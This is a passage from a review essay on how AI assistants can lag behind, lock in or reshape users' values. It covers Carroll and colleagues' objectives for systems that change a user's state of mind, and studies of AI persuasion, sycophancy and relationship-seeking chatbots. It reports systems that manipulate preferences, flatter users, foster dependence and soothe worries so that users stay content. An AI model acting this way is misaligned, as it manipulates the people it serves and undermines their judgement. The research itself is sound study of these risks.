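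In simulation, this freed users after a shock, but only temporarily if the assistant's learning rate stayed low. The assistant's model was still close to the old values, so when the pull returned, it moved the user part of the way back. Raising λ as the distance from E grew largely solved this problem. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustments may themselves cause swings.

The harder problem is that the remedy requires the assistant to know E. An assistant has at best some evidence of what its user values now, and no direct evidence of what she ought to value under current conditions. The paper acknowledges that developers would need a substitute signal. Friction with other people is an obvious candidate, but it doesn't show who is right. If the learner's friends think paying a human tutor is silly, she may be behind the times, or she may have noticed something they haven't. An assistant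 that dropped her old values whenever she disagreed with the people around her would in effect help them change her mind.

Raising the learning rate by a fixed amount avoids this, because it requires knowing only V. In the table above, it removes most of the extra lag. It appears to have almost no downside there only because the model leaves out noise in what the assistant observes. Current systems seem to be some way from learning too fast. *AlpsBench* (2026), a set of tests built on real conversations, found that language models had difficulty with changes in users' preferences. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether an assistant with both an old and an updated preference in memory wrongly follows the old one.

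### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

The model defines utility as closeness to E, so it counts anything that slows a person's approach to E as harm. This is reasonable if E stands for, say, learning to cooperate with new neighbours, but not if the environment is getting worse. Tomašev and colleagues give the erosion of human rights protections as an example, and accept that ties to earlier values might then protect people. The equations don't distinguish between the two cases. If the drift were towards cruelty, the model would still count a lag of 0.24 as harm, even though the lag would measure how far assistants had kept their users from becoming cruel.

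The pull also has no benefits in the model. It never helps a user stay steady through a bad week or remember a promise, so the proof that the best pull is zero follows quite directly from the model's assumptions. The model also assumes that a capable assistant does nothing better than its user could. Because the assistant acts on values that are always more out of date than hers, every task she delegates goes slightly worse.

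At the default settings and with a steady drift, a user with an assistant has about 1.7 per cent less utility than a person without one. An assistant that made her results 2 per cent better would more than offset this loss. With a pull of 0.5, the improvement would have to be about 14 per cent. People would probably accept either loss in exchange for help with their taxes. They might be wrong to accept it for help in deciding how to vote, but the model has only one kind of utility, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases. The paper suggests adding capability to the formula for use, since people may choose a better assistant that matches them less well.

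There is also little evidence for the pull itself. Tomašev and colleagues chose values of α without estimating them from data. They cite experiments in which language models changed people's opinions, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting shifts in moral values. But researchers chose the direction of those shifts. The findings support the claim that assistants can influence people, but provide little evidence about whether an ordinary assistant draws its user towards her own past. An assistant that is good at suggesting unfamiliar books might draw her away from it.

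Several other simplifications could change the result in either direction. Everyone in the model has an assistant with the same settings. Values respond smoothly to each force, so nobody holds a value more firmly when pushed to change it. Nobody is born or dies, so the paper's claims cover only change within a generation. This leaves out one way societies change their values, through the arrival of young people for whom no assistant has an old record.

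The view holds up only as a conditional claim. If assistants draw people towards an outdated picture of themselves, the delay in their values changing grows with the ratio of influence to learning speed, and users may not notice. This gives researchers two quantities to measure, and they have so far made more progress on learning speed.

### When everyone learns from the same model

In the Google DeepMind model, each person has an assistant that learns only from her. In practice, a few language models serve very large numbers of people, and developers train later versions on what those people write and choose. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this creates a feedback loop. A language model learns a common belief from people and repeats it to them. They become more confident in it, partly because they mistake the assistant for an independent source. Developers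 then train the next version on what these more confident people write, so the same opinion is counted again in each round.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and n people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. At each step each person takes a new measurement, which contains some random error. She combines her own measurements with the AI system's current estimate, and the AI system combines everyone's estimates. People don't talk to one another. Let a be the weight that the AI system gives to each person's reported confidence, and b the weight that each person gives to the AI system's. A weight of 1 means full trust. The group goes wrong if:

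n · a · b > 1

With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when a and b are both slightly above 0.1. The product is the factor by which confidence grows on each trip around the loop, from the AI system to the people and back. When it is above 1, confidence from the loop grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates only steadily, so new measurements eventually have little effect. In numerical tests, all 15 runs approached the true value when the product was 0.9, and every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

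The theorem as printed refers to people's private estimates, but this can't be right, because those depend only on each person's own measurements and always approach the truth. The proof concerns the combined estimates, for which the result makes sense. But "false" can mean very slightly false. With 100 people and a product of 1.1, the equations imply a permanent error of roughly 2 per cent of the typical error in a single measurement, because the group has already averaged thousands of measurements before it stops learning from new ones. The greater danger is that the group would be almost unable to respond if the right answer later changed. For values, which have no fixed true answer, that is the more relevant worry.

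Qiu and colleagues note that a large group doesn't guarantee lock-in, since people tend to trust each member less as the group grows. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion also work against the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues leave open how these forces would balance.

They then simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each held an opinion taken from an online debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model, which could see the group's opinions. A different model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On all four subjects, the group's opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Two opposing camps on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire had damaged her legacy as a judge merged into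 a single cluster within 200 rounds.

This shows that the loop can produce agreement, though the instructions made agreement considerably easier to reach. They described the authority as having expertise and specified how much the simulated people should trust it. They also required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and forbade calling the issue complex, which may explain why the groups ended at the extremes. All the participants were copies of one model, and they received no outside news.

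### Evidence from a year of ChatGPT conversations

The paper analyses real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. WildChat contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked mostly automated. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis uses the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

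They wanted to know whether the concepts in people's messages were becoming more alike. For this they devised a measure called lineage diversity:

D = 1 − log(average of T / B) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree. For each pair of concepts in the messages, B is the number of concepts on the smallest branch that contains both. D is 0 if the concepts are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, D would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of 1,000.

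Simple trends over the year were mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Diversity across all concepts fell for both models. The researchers suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but say this wouldn't fully explain the difference for value-laden concepts.

The stronger test uses the three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden bend in the diversity trend at one of these dates would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards by a statistically significant amount at all three dates. For one of the GPT-3.5 switches, the result depended on the measure, and on one measure diversity appeared to rise.

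A further analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and estimated how much each new version changed the diversity of a user's messages, after allowing for the date, language, length of conversation and other differences. The regression's own figures make it possible to express each effect in standard deviations of the variation that it left unexplained:

| Measure of diversity | Change per new version | p-value |
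|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts (main measure) | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Spread of concepts across topics, value-laden | −0.14 | 0.035 |
| Difference in topics between conversations, value-laden | −0.14 | 0.030 |
| Depth in the tree at which concepts meet, value-laden | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Lineage diversity, automated use removed | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | −0.04 | 0.50 |

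All six estimates are negative (the fourth is too small to show at two decimal places), which weakly supports the hypothesis. But the effects are small, and the result for the main measure is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Two of the other results are significant at that level, but they would not be after a strict correction for running six tests.

A bend could have other causes. A new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others, leading people to ask it different questions. Some users may have left for other companies' assistants, although Qiu and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to have happened on exactly the dates needed to explain the bend. Light users showed more diversity the more they used the assistant, perhaps because those who found it unhelpful gave up early or because newcomers were still discovering what it could do. The GPT-4 data also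 have a four-month gap. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

Even if the new versions did cause the drops, that wouldn't by itself show that people's values had narrowed. The measure covers what people wrote about in their messages, and someone who used to ask ChatGPT about religion and now asks only about rent control hasn't necessarily changed her views on either. The analysis also doesn't establish that the new versions had absorbed beliefs from earlier users, which is the most important part of the loop. A new version could give narrower answers for unrelated reasons and have the same effect. *MemBubble* (2026), for example, studies how an assistant's memory can reduce the variety of its responses to open-ended tasks without retraining.

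The WildChat data can't test the Google DeepMind model. If each assistant held its user to her own past values, people would change later but stay as different from one another as before. To detect this delay, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, before and after an event that changed many minds. They could give some participants an assistant that kept its old memories and others one that regularly discarded them. If the model is right, the first group should change their views more slowly, but both groups should end up with similar views. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

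## The view that AI alters the preferences it is meant to serve

An assistant could follow its user's preferences without any lag and still do harm if its own suggestions had changed them. Suppose an app fills a man's evenings with short videos until he wants little else, then promptly supplies more. The app is tracking his preferences very well by every measure. Critics conclude that satisfying preferences is an unsafe aim for any system that can alter them. The aim may not even be well defined, because what the man wants depends on whether someone asks him before or after he watches the videos.

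Faster learning reduces lock-in, but it doesn't help when an assistant alters its user's preferences. It keeps the assistant's model of her preferences up to date whether she changed them herself or the assistant did.

### How the concern grew out of recommender systems

Much of the early work on this problem concerned recommender systems, the software that chooses which video, post or product a person sees next. Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for satisfying people's future preferences can score higher by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Some researchers proposed that recommenders should plan only one step ahead, so that training would never reward them for changing what a user clicks on later. YouTube's engineers tried planning further ahead, partly to get rid of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust the site less.

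Carroll and colleagues argue that both sides were partly right. A longer planning horizon lets a system influence people slowly, such as by building a habit over weeks, and makes changing someone worthwhile even if the system does worse at first. But it also makes the system account for delayed harms, such as those of clickbait. Lengthening the horizon might therefore remove clickbait but introduce addiction. In 2024 they still considered it an open question whether recommenders in real use had found harmful long-term strategies.

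Other researchers tried to limit influence directly. In 2022, Carroll and three co-authors used simulated users to estimate how preferences would shift without a recommender, and penalised the shifts that the recommender induced. The same year, Dean and Morgenstern suggested aiming for stable preferences. Both teams assumed an answer about which changes are bad, without comparing it with the alternatives.

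### A decision process in which the user's judgement can change

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task in which a system acts repeatedly. It combines a reward function with a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. The reward function becomes R_θ, with θ drawn from a set Θ of possible states of the user's mind, and the transition function now covers changes in θ too:

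transition: T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In an ordinary process, an action affects only the next state of the world, s′. In this framework, it also affects the user's next state of mind, θ′, which changes how she will score everything that follows. θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards from feedback don't separate them. The framework therefore covers more than changes in preferences. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast may count as having a new reward function.

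Under the paper's definition, a system influences a user if her states of mind follow a different course, or have different probabilities, than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best under that objective influences her. Neither definition requires intent, and even random suggestions count as influence if they happen to shift her tastes.

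Suppose an app suggests either a walk or a social media feed on each of two evenings, and its user follows the suggestion. At first she values a walk at 5 and the feed at 3. One evening on the feed changes her for good, and she then values a walk at 1 and the feed at 10. The app has four possible plans:

| Plan | Score by her first self | Score by the self of each evening | Score by her changed self |
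|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, walk | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Walk, feed | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Feed, walk | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Feed, feed | 6 | 13 | 20 |

Her first self would choose two walks, and her changed self would choose two evenings of the feed. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every reward function the user could come to have. The mathematics doesn't determine how a developer should combine the scores, but once the developer decides, the problem turns back into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.

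### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

The paper compares eight objectives. For the table, suppose that without the app the user would have taken two walks and kept her first preferences:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best plan for the app |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self of each moment | Feed, feed |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Feed, feed |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Walk, walk |
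| Natural shifts | The selves she would have been without the system | Walk, walk |
| Constrained real-time | The self of each moment, but only for plans that leave her preferences on their natural course | Walk, walk |
| Myopic reward | The self of each moment, planning one step at a time | Walk, walk |
| Privileged reward | One self that the developer picks | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, compared with inaction | Walk, walk |

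Real-time reward can favour influencing a person, even though it seems reasonable to judge each moment by the preferences she has at the time. Under this objective, the nudge loses 2 points on the first evening and gains 5 on every later one. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases where a single irreversible change is possible and nothing is random. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough. They compare this objective to that of recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time, since each click reflects the user's state of mind when she makes it.

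Real-time reward's total of 13 adds 3 points from the first self to 10 from the changed self, so it can be called better than 10 only if both selves use the same scale. If the changed self gives scores twice as high, her 10 for the feed is worth 5 on the old scale, the total falls to 8, and the nudge no longer gives the higher total. The first self also can't protect herself by objecting more strongly. If she scored the feed at −1, the total would fall to 9 and the walks would win, but the changed self could then raise her own score to 12 and reverse the result.

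The final reward objective gives even more scope for influence, because it ignores the person's earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to this objective, since annotators judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them. The comparison is loose because the annotator usually isn't the user, so the incentive is to influence the annotator, and because ordinary RLHF also resembles the myopic objective in scoring one response at a time.

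Initial reward ignores later changes in preference, which solves the problem for the walker. But a user who starts out preferring the feed will get the feed forever, and if she somehow came to prefer walks, the best policy by this standard would be to change her back. Retraining doesn't necessarily fix this, because a person who has been kept in one state of mind may sincerely ask to stay there.

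Maximizing initial reward can also push people away from their first preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his first self would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. An assistant that maximized real-time reward, which did badly for the walker, would leave him alone, because his misery would lower the reward.

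Two of the other objectives use the user's natural development as a guide. Under natural shifts, a system can follow her as she matures but has no incentive to help her improve on the course she would have taken anyway, and it would still push the poet into poetry. The constrained version forbids any influence on her preferences, so it would rule out a tutor who gave a pupil a love of Italian. Myopic reward worked for the walker only because she disliked the feed at first. If she had valued it at 6, a one-step planner would have shown it to her on the first evening. Privileged reward works if the developer picks the right self, such as the informed self that many philosophers favour, but someone has to decide what that self wants.

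The objectives that keep the walker walking, as most people would prefer, can also prevent a change that people would welcome. A tired user might value the feed at 5 and a walk at 3, but after one walk value walks at 10 and the feed at 1. The numbers are the same as in the walker's case, with the activities swapped, so the same objectives would keep this user from walking. Carroll and colleagues make the point with a man whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist and a woman whom an AI trainer could nudge into exercising. The two problems are mathematically identical, so if people judge the influence bad in one and good in the other, no formula based only on the scores can match both judgements.

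These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The numbers are invented, and the comparison with real training methods assumes, among other things, that a system can work out a user's state of mind from its data. If it can't, the learned reward would mix the views of different people in different moods. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this mixture would be any safer, but they don't test it. The examples also don't show whether deployed systems shift people's preferences, which is an empirical question.

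### Why a rule against harming any self favours inaction

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. A policy π passes if its expected total score, EU, meets this condition:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off.

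In the walking example, inaction scores 10 for the first self and 2 for the changed self. For the first self, two evenings of the feed score only 6 and the two mixed plans score 8 each, so all three plans fail. Two walks pass, but the user would have taken them without the app.

The rule favours inaction because it gives every possible self a veto. Θ contains every state of mind that some policy could produce, including those that only manipulation would. If the app could make its user loathe exercise, that possible self could veto a reminder to go for a walk, even if the user never actually changed in this way. As a rough illustration, suppose each possible self has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a given action. The action then passes about 35 per cent of the time with ten selves and about 0.5 per cent with fifty. More persuasive systems can produce more states of mind,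 so the rule should become harder to satisfy as systems improve.

The rule permits some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck but could become either a cook or a teacher. Each possible self prefers her own career, but both prefer either career to staying stuck, so an assistant may help Taylor into one of them. The rule works well when a person's possible selves disagree about what is best but agree that the present situation is bad.

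The rule also depends heavily on what inaction means. Suppose that without the app the user would have spent both evenings staring at a wall, which both her selves value at 0. Then all four plans pass, including the one that gets her hooked on the feed, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the walks. For a recommender, it isn't clear what inaction would be, since the page has to show something. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define, and suggest that if no useful policy passes the test, developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

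### Constructive Alignment and limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) regard this conservatism as a reason to stop looking for neutrality. They argue that people construct preferences through experience, tools and other people, so any system a person uses heavily will help shape that person's preferences. They conclude that developers should measure this influence and keep it within limits.

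Their model separates the user's beliefs b from her preferences θ, and divides θ into layers: passing wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. It also separates a system's action a from the interaction structure m, meaning the layout, framing and questions through which the action reaches her. Designers control m, so a change in the user may be their doing even when the trained model behaves well. The system tries to increase its estimate of her well-being, subject to five constraints:

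1. Inner coherence limits the total conflict between the layers of her preferences over time.
2. Reflective endorsement limits how much she regrets the whole course of events when she looks back at the end.
3. Bounded influence limits how far, and how fast, her preferences move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
4. Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences should not be expected to grow.
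5. Empowerment favours keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but it is the designers who choose them, and a particular user may not share them. They also don't all protect her from manipulation. In the walking example, the changed self is delighted with the feed, so reflective endorsement raises no objection. She may feel little inner conflict either, especially if the feed has worn down the values that used to make her feel guilty. Epistemic integrity helps only if the app misled her about facts. Most of the work falls to bounded influence, which has two parts:

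total over all steps of d(θ under the policy, θ under the baseline) ≤ B

d at any single step ≤ δ

Here d measures the distance between her expected preferences under the two policies. If d adds up the changes in her two values, the feed moves her by 4 + 7 = 11 units, and any δ below 11 prevents a change this sudden. The budget B is harder to defend because a lasting change draws on it at every step. A shift of one unit that persists for 100 evenings uses as much of the budget as a shift of ten units that wears off after ten. A tutor who gave someone a lifelong love of Italian would eventually exceed any fixed budget.

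Comparing expected preferences also misses some influence. Suppose a system had an even chance of pushing a moderate voter far to the left or equally far to the right. Her expected position would stay in the middle, so the formula would show no influence. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix this.

The baseline may matter more than either limit. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system could be a human tutor, so an AI tutor could change the woman learning Italian about as much as a good teacher would. That is more sensible than comparing the AI tutor with no tutoring, but someone must first decide which changes a good teacher ought to cause, and that decision settles much of the question. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline suits cases of manipulation better than cases where a person's existing preferences come from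 addiction or discrimination.

Kanwal and Tran describe their proposal as a starting point and leave the layers, distances and limits for others to specify. Its main advantage over a single objective is that it makes these choices explicit and separate, so people can argue about them. A developer would still need to estimate how a person's preferences would have changed without the system, and the paper gives no tested way to do this.

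### Aiming at norms instead of preferences

If preferences are this unstable, developers could aim at something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A narrow system would follow the standards of its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The researchers expect many systems with different standards, instead of one powerful system that serves everyone's combined preferences.

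This would remove part of the incentive to manipulate. A doctor who gets a patient addicted to painkillers has behaved badly even if the patient is grateful for each prescription. If developers judged a system the same way, it would gain nothing by manipulating users into feeling grateful. The proposal also handles the swapped example better than the scores do, because the standards for a fitness coach and a social media company can differ even when the numbers are identical.

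But standards come from people's judgements, and AI could shift those too. If most people grew used to assistants that flatter them, they might come to see flattery as part of the job. Automation may also create roles with no settled standards, such as AI companion. Existing standards can also conflict. For example, a good assistant should respect a user's decisions and help her keep her commitments, but somebody has to decide which matters more when she wants to break one. Standards that never changed could also produce lock-in, as in the Google DeepMind model, where fixed principles keep pulling every user towards one point.

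"Full-Stack Alignment" extends this approach from software to the organisations and institutions around it. According to Kanwal and Tran, it calls for "thick" descriptions of norms, roles and obligations that keep their meaning across levels, and for each level to justify itself to the others. This matters because a well-designed assistant can still do harm if its owner profits from the time people spend on it. Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal describes what coherence should look like without giving a training or control method that would produce it. Their own constraints are closer to something an engineer could build, but also lack a worked-out method.

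### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

People often approve of attempts to change preferences. Schools try to make children fairer and more patient, and health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. A ban on all influence by AI would rule out systems that do the same, including tutors and therapy chatbots whose users want to change. But it is hard to say what separates this kind of influence from manipulation.

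L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a successful manipulator passes this test easily, because the victim now holds the opinions the manipulator wanted. In the walking example, the changed self scores the nudge at 20 and the walks at 2. Pettigrew's stricter test requires people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it, and Carroll and colleagues present their own rule as a generalisation of this test.

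The stricter test would also seem to forbid nudging the tired user off the sofa, since she doesn't want a walk. Pettigrew partly avoids this by asking for her overall judgement, which gives some weight to how she feels at other times. She may not want to go out tonight but, thinking about her life as a whole, still agree that she would be glad if something made her go. The walker would be less likely to say this about the feed.

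It would help to know the user's meta-preferences, including what she asked the assistant beforehand to do if her preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. Her original request gives the assistant some authority to refuse, but people are also entitled to change their minds. In another version, the assistant has learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her diet, which would have horrified her earlier self.

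In that version, the objection is partly that the assistant changed Alice's mind by making her worry less, whether or not she had good reason to worry. The same change would be much easier to accept if the assistant had shown her sound evidence that her health had improved. It also seems relevant whether she could have noticed and resisted the change. But a list of scores includes none of this, and the basic DR-MDP can't directly express a preference about how one's own preferences change. Carroll and colleagues think it would help to let reward functions score such changes. They also take some comfort from the fact that people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of when it is right to change somebody.

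### Which self should decide

Even an honest and welcome influence may change a person's values so that her earlier and later selves disagree. A standard example is having a child, which people can't fully imagine beforehand and judge by different values afterwards. If they decide by their present values, they ignore the person who will live with the result, but if they decide by their future values, they act on standards they don't yet hold. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that such decisions have no rational basis. If so, an assistant couldn't find the right answer by learning more about its user, because her present preferences wouldn't contain one.

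One objection is that some of these decisions seem better than others. Training as a nurse and joining a cult may both change what a person values, yet few people would call them equally reasonable. An assistant might also know more than the person deciding. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could learn from many other people's records how preferences develop, if people in the same state of mind change in the same ways. If that worked, the assistant could tell the person roughly how she would feel afterwards. This answers only the part of Paul's argument about ignorance, because the walker could know for certain that she would come to value the feed at 10 and still have no idea whether to care about that.

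Pettigrew's answer, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is to give each self a weight and take the average. With two selves, the formula is:

value of a plan = (1 − w) · first self's score + w · changed self's score

Two walks are then worth 10 − 8w and two evenings of the feed 6 + 14w, so the feed wins if w is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The method allows a decision, but even a small weight on the manufactured self is enough to justify creating her. To prevent this, w would have to depend on how that self came about, and setting it would again require deciding which influences are legitimate.

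Paul wasn't persuaded by Pettigrew's theory. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant step forward but raise two further difficulties. One is that a person's scores may already include her concern for her future selves. If the walker gave the feed a low score partly because she dreads becoming someone who loves it, a separate weight for that future self would count that dread twice.

The other difficulty is that the weights may change along with the person. Suppose the walker gives her changed self a weight of 10 per cent, and plans to go back to walking if she ever spends an evening on the feed by accident. This plan is right by her present weights, since a walk on the second evening is worth 4.6 and the feed 3.7. But after that evening she may give her new self 90 per cent. That would make the feed worth 9.3 and a walk 1.4, so she would abandon the plan. An assistant could keep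 to the original weights where a person wouldn't, as long as she couldn't switch it off. But it would have to refuse what she now asks for, just as it would have to refuse Alice her burger.

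## How far AI has been shown to change what people think and want

Whether an assistant can hold people to their old values, or give them new ones, depends on how strong and lasting its influence is. If the influence is weak or soon fades, the main problem is that the assistant lags behind people's changing preferences, and tracking them better would solve much of it. Worries about lock-in and manipulation are much more justified if the influence is strong and persists.

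It also matters whether AI changes people's preferences or only their beliefs, opinions and choices. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman learning Italian that pupils with human tutors develop better accents. She may then believe this, agree that schools should hire more tutors, and book one herself. Her belief, opinion and choice would all have changed, but her preference may not have, since she may have wanted a good accent from the start. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions, and few last long enough to distinguish a change in opinion from a change in preference.

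### Persuasion in a single conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with unusually skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a model or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

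Compared with the control group, people who talked to the models moved about 13 points towards the position the models argued for. Random members of the public moved people 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. After another eight hours practising against the AI that had outperformed them, they moved people 9.7 points, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

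The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they wrote more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also closely predicted its effect, which suggests that much of the change in opinion came through changes in belief. But participants were poor at spotting false claims, and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. So participants' new opinions weren't necessarily closer to the ones they would hold if they were well informed.

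In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference between the persuaders was large, but the money at stake was small and unexpected. Participants may also have given more because they had just heard what a donation can do, without caring more about children than before.

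In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. They had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their policy opinions, a median of ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the donors received a new £1, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the donors gave.

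One conversation can still have a small effect most of a year later, which is longer than earlier researchers had followed people. But about 85 per cent of the effect disappeared. The effect on donations also disappeared, which suggests that most donors hadn't acquired a much stronger wish to give.

Older experiments fit this picture, with one partial exception. Tomašev and colleagues cite two that fit. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy. In debates run by Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about its opponent. The partial exception is a study by Costello and colleagues (2024), in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect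 lasted at least two months. But a conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, so a person who stops believing one may keep all her preferences.

### What happens when an assistant agrees with its user

Sycophancy is closer to ordinary use, because nobody has to instruct the assistant to argue for a position. It is also directly relevant to lock-in, because an assistant that endorses whatever its user already thinks should make her slower to change her mind.

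*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. Telling them that the reply came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference.

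Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more, which supports Carroll and colleagues' worry that training on immediate ratings rewards flattery.

The experiments have two limits. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after one exchange, so we don't know whether participants later apologised. In the imagined quarrels, the non-sycophantic reply also sided with the people who had judged the user to be in the wrong. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from this criticism rather than from the praise the other group received.

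Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) partly addressed both limits in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with a model had 12 conversations about personal matters. The main comparison was with the neutral model, which took no side.

The effects were small. People still preferred to take problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic model narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It also lowered satisfaction with their real social lives from 5.70 to 5.51. That is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, which would put the average person in the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The researchers found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others,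 how well others seemed to understand them, or their intellectual humility (readiness to accept that they might be wrong).

The result for humility counts somewhat against the stronger fears about lock-in. One flattering chat can make a person more certain about a particular quarrel, but 12 such chats did not make people noticeably more closed-minded in general. Neither experiment tests whether an assistant draws people back towards its outdated impression of them. Ibrahim and colleagues wiped the model's memory after every conversation, so it had no earlier impression to draw on.

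In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three styles of AI assistant, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. If people choose assistants this way, offering them a choice of styles won't remove much sycophancy.

### Wanting an assistant more while liking it less

The best evidence about preferences themselves comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model more or less "relationship-seeking" by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user,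 while the least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking separately from wanting, because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as with gambling. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had warmed to the colder versions. Yet those who had used the relationship-seeking versions finished the month 5.8 points more eager to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for how eager they were at the start. They were also about 6 points sadder each week when the conversations ended.

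A change of belief alone does not easily explain this. Participants found the two kinds of model equally helpful, and if they had only learned that friendly AI was good company, their liking should have held up better. But their beliefs also changed over the month. Users of the relationship-seeking versions saw the model more as a friend, and their belief that AI is conscious rose by about 5 points relative to the other group. People who think they are leaving a conscious friend have a reason to want more time with it that has little to do with their tastes.

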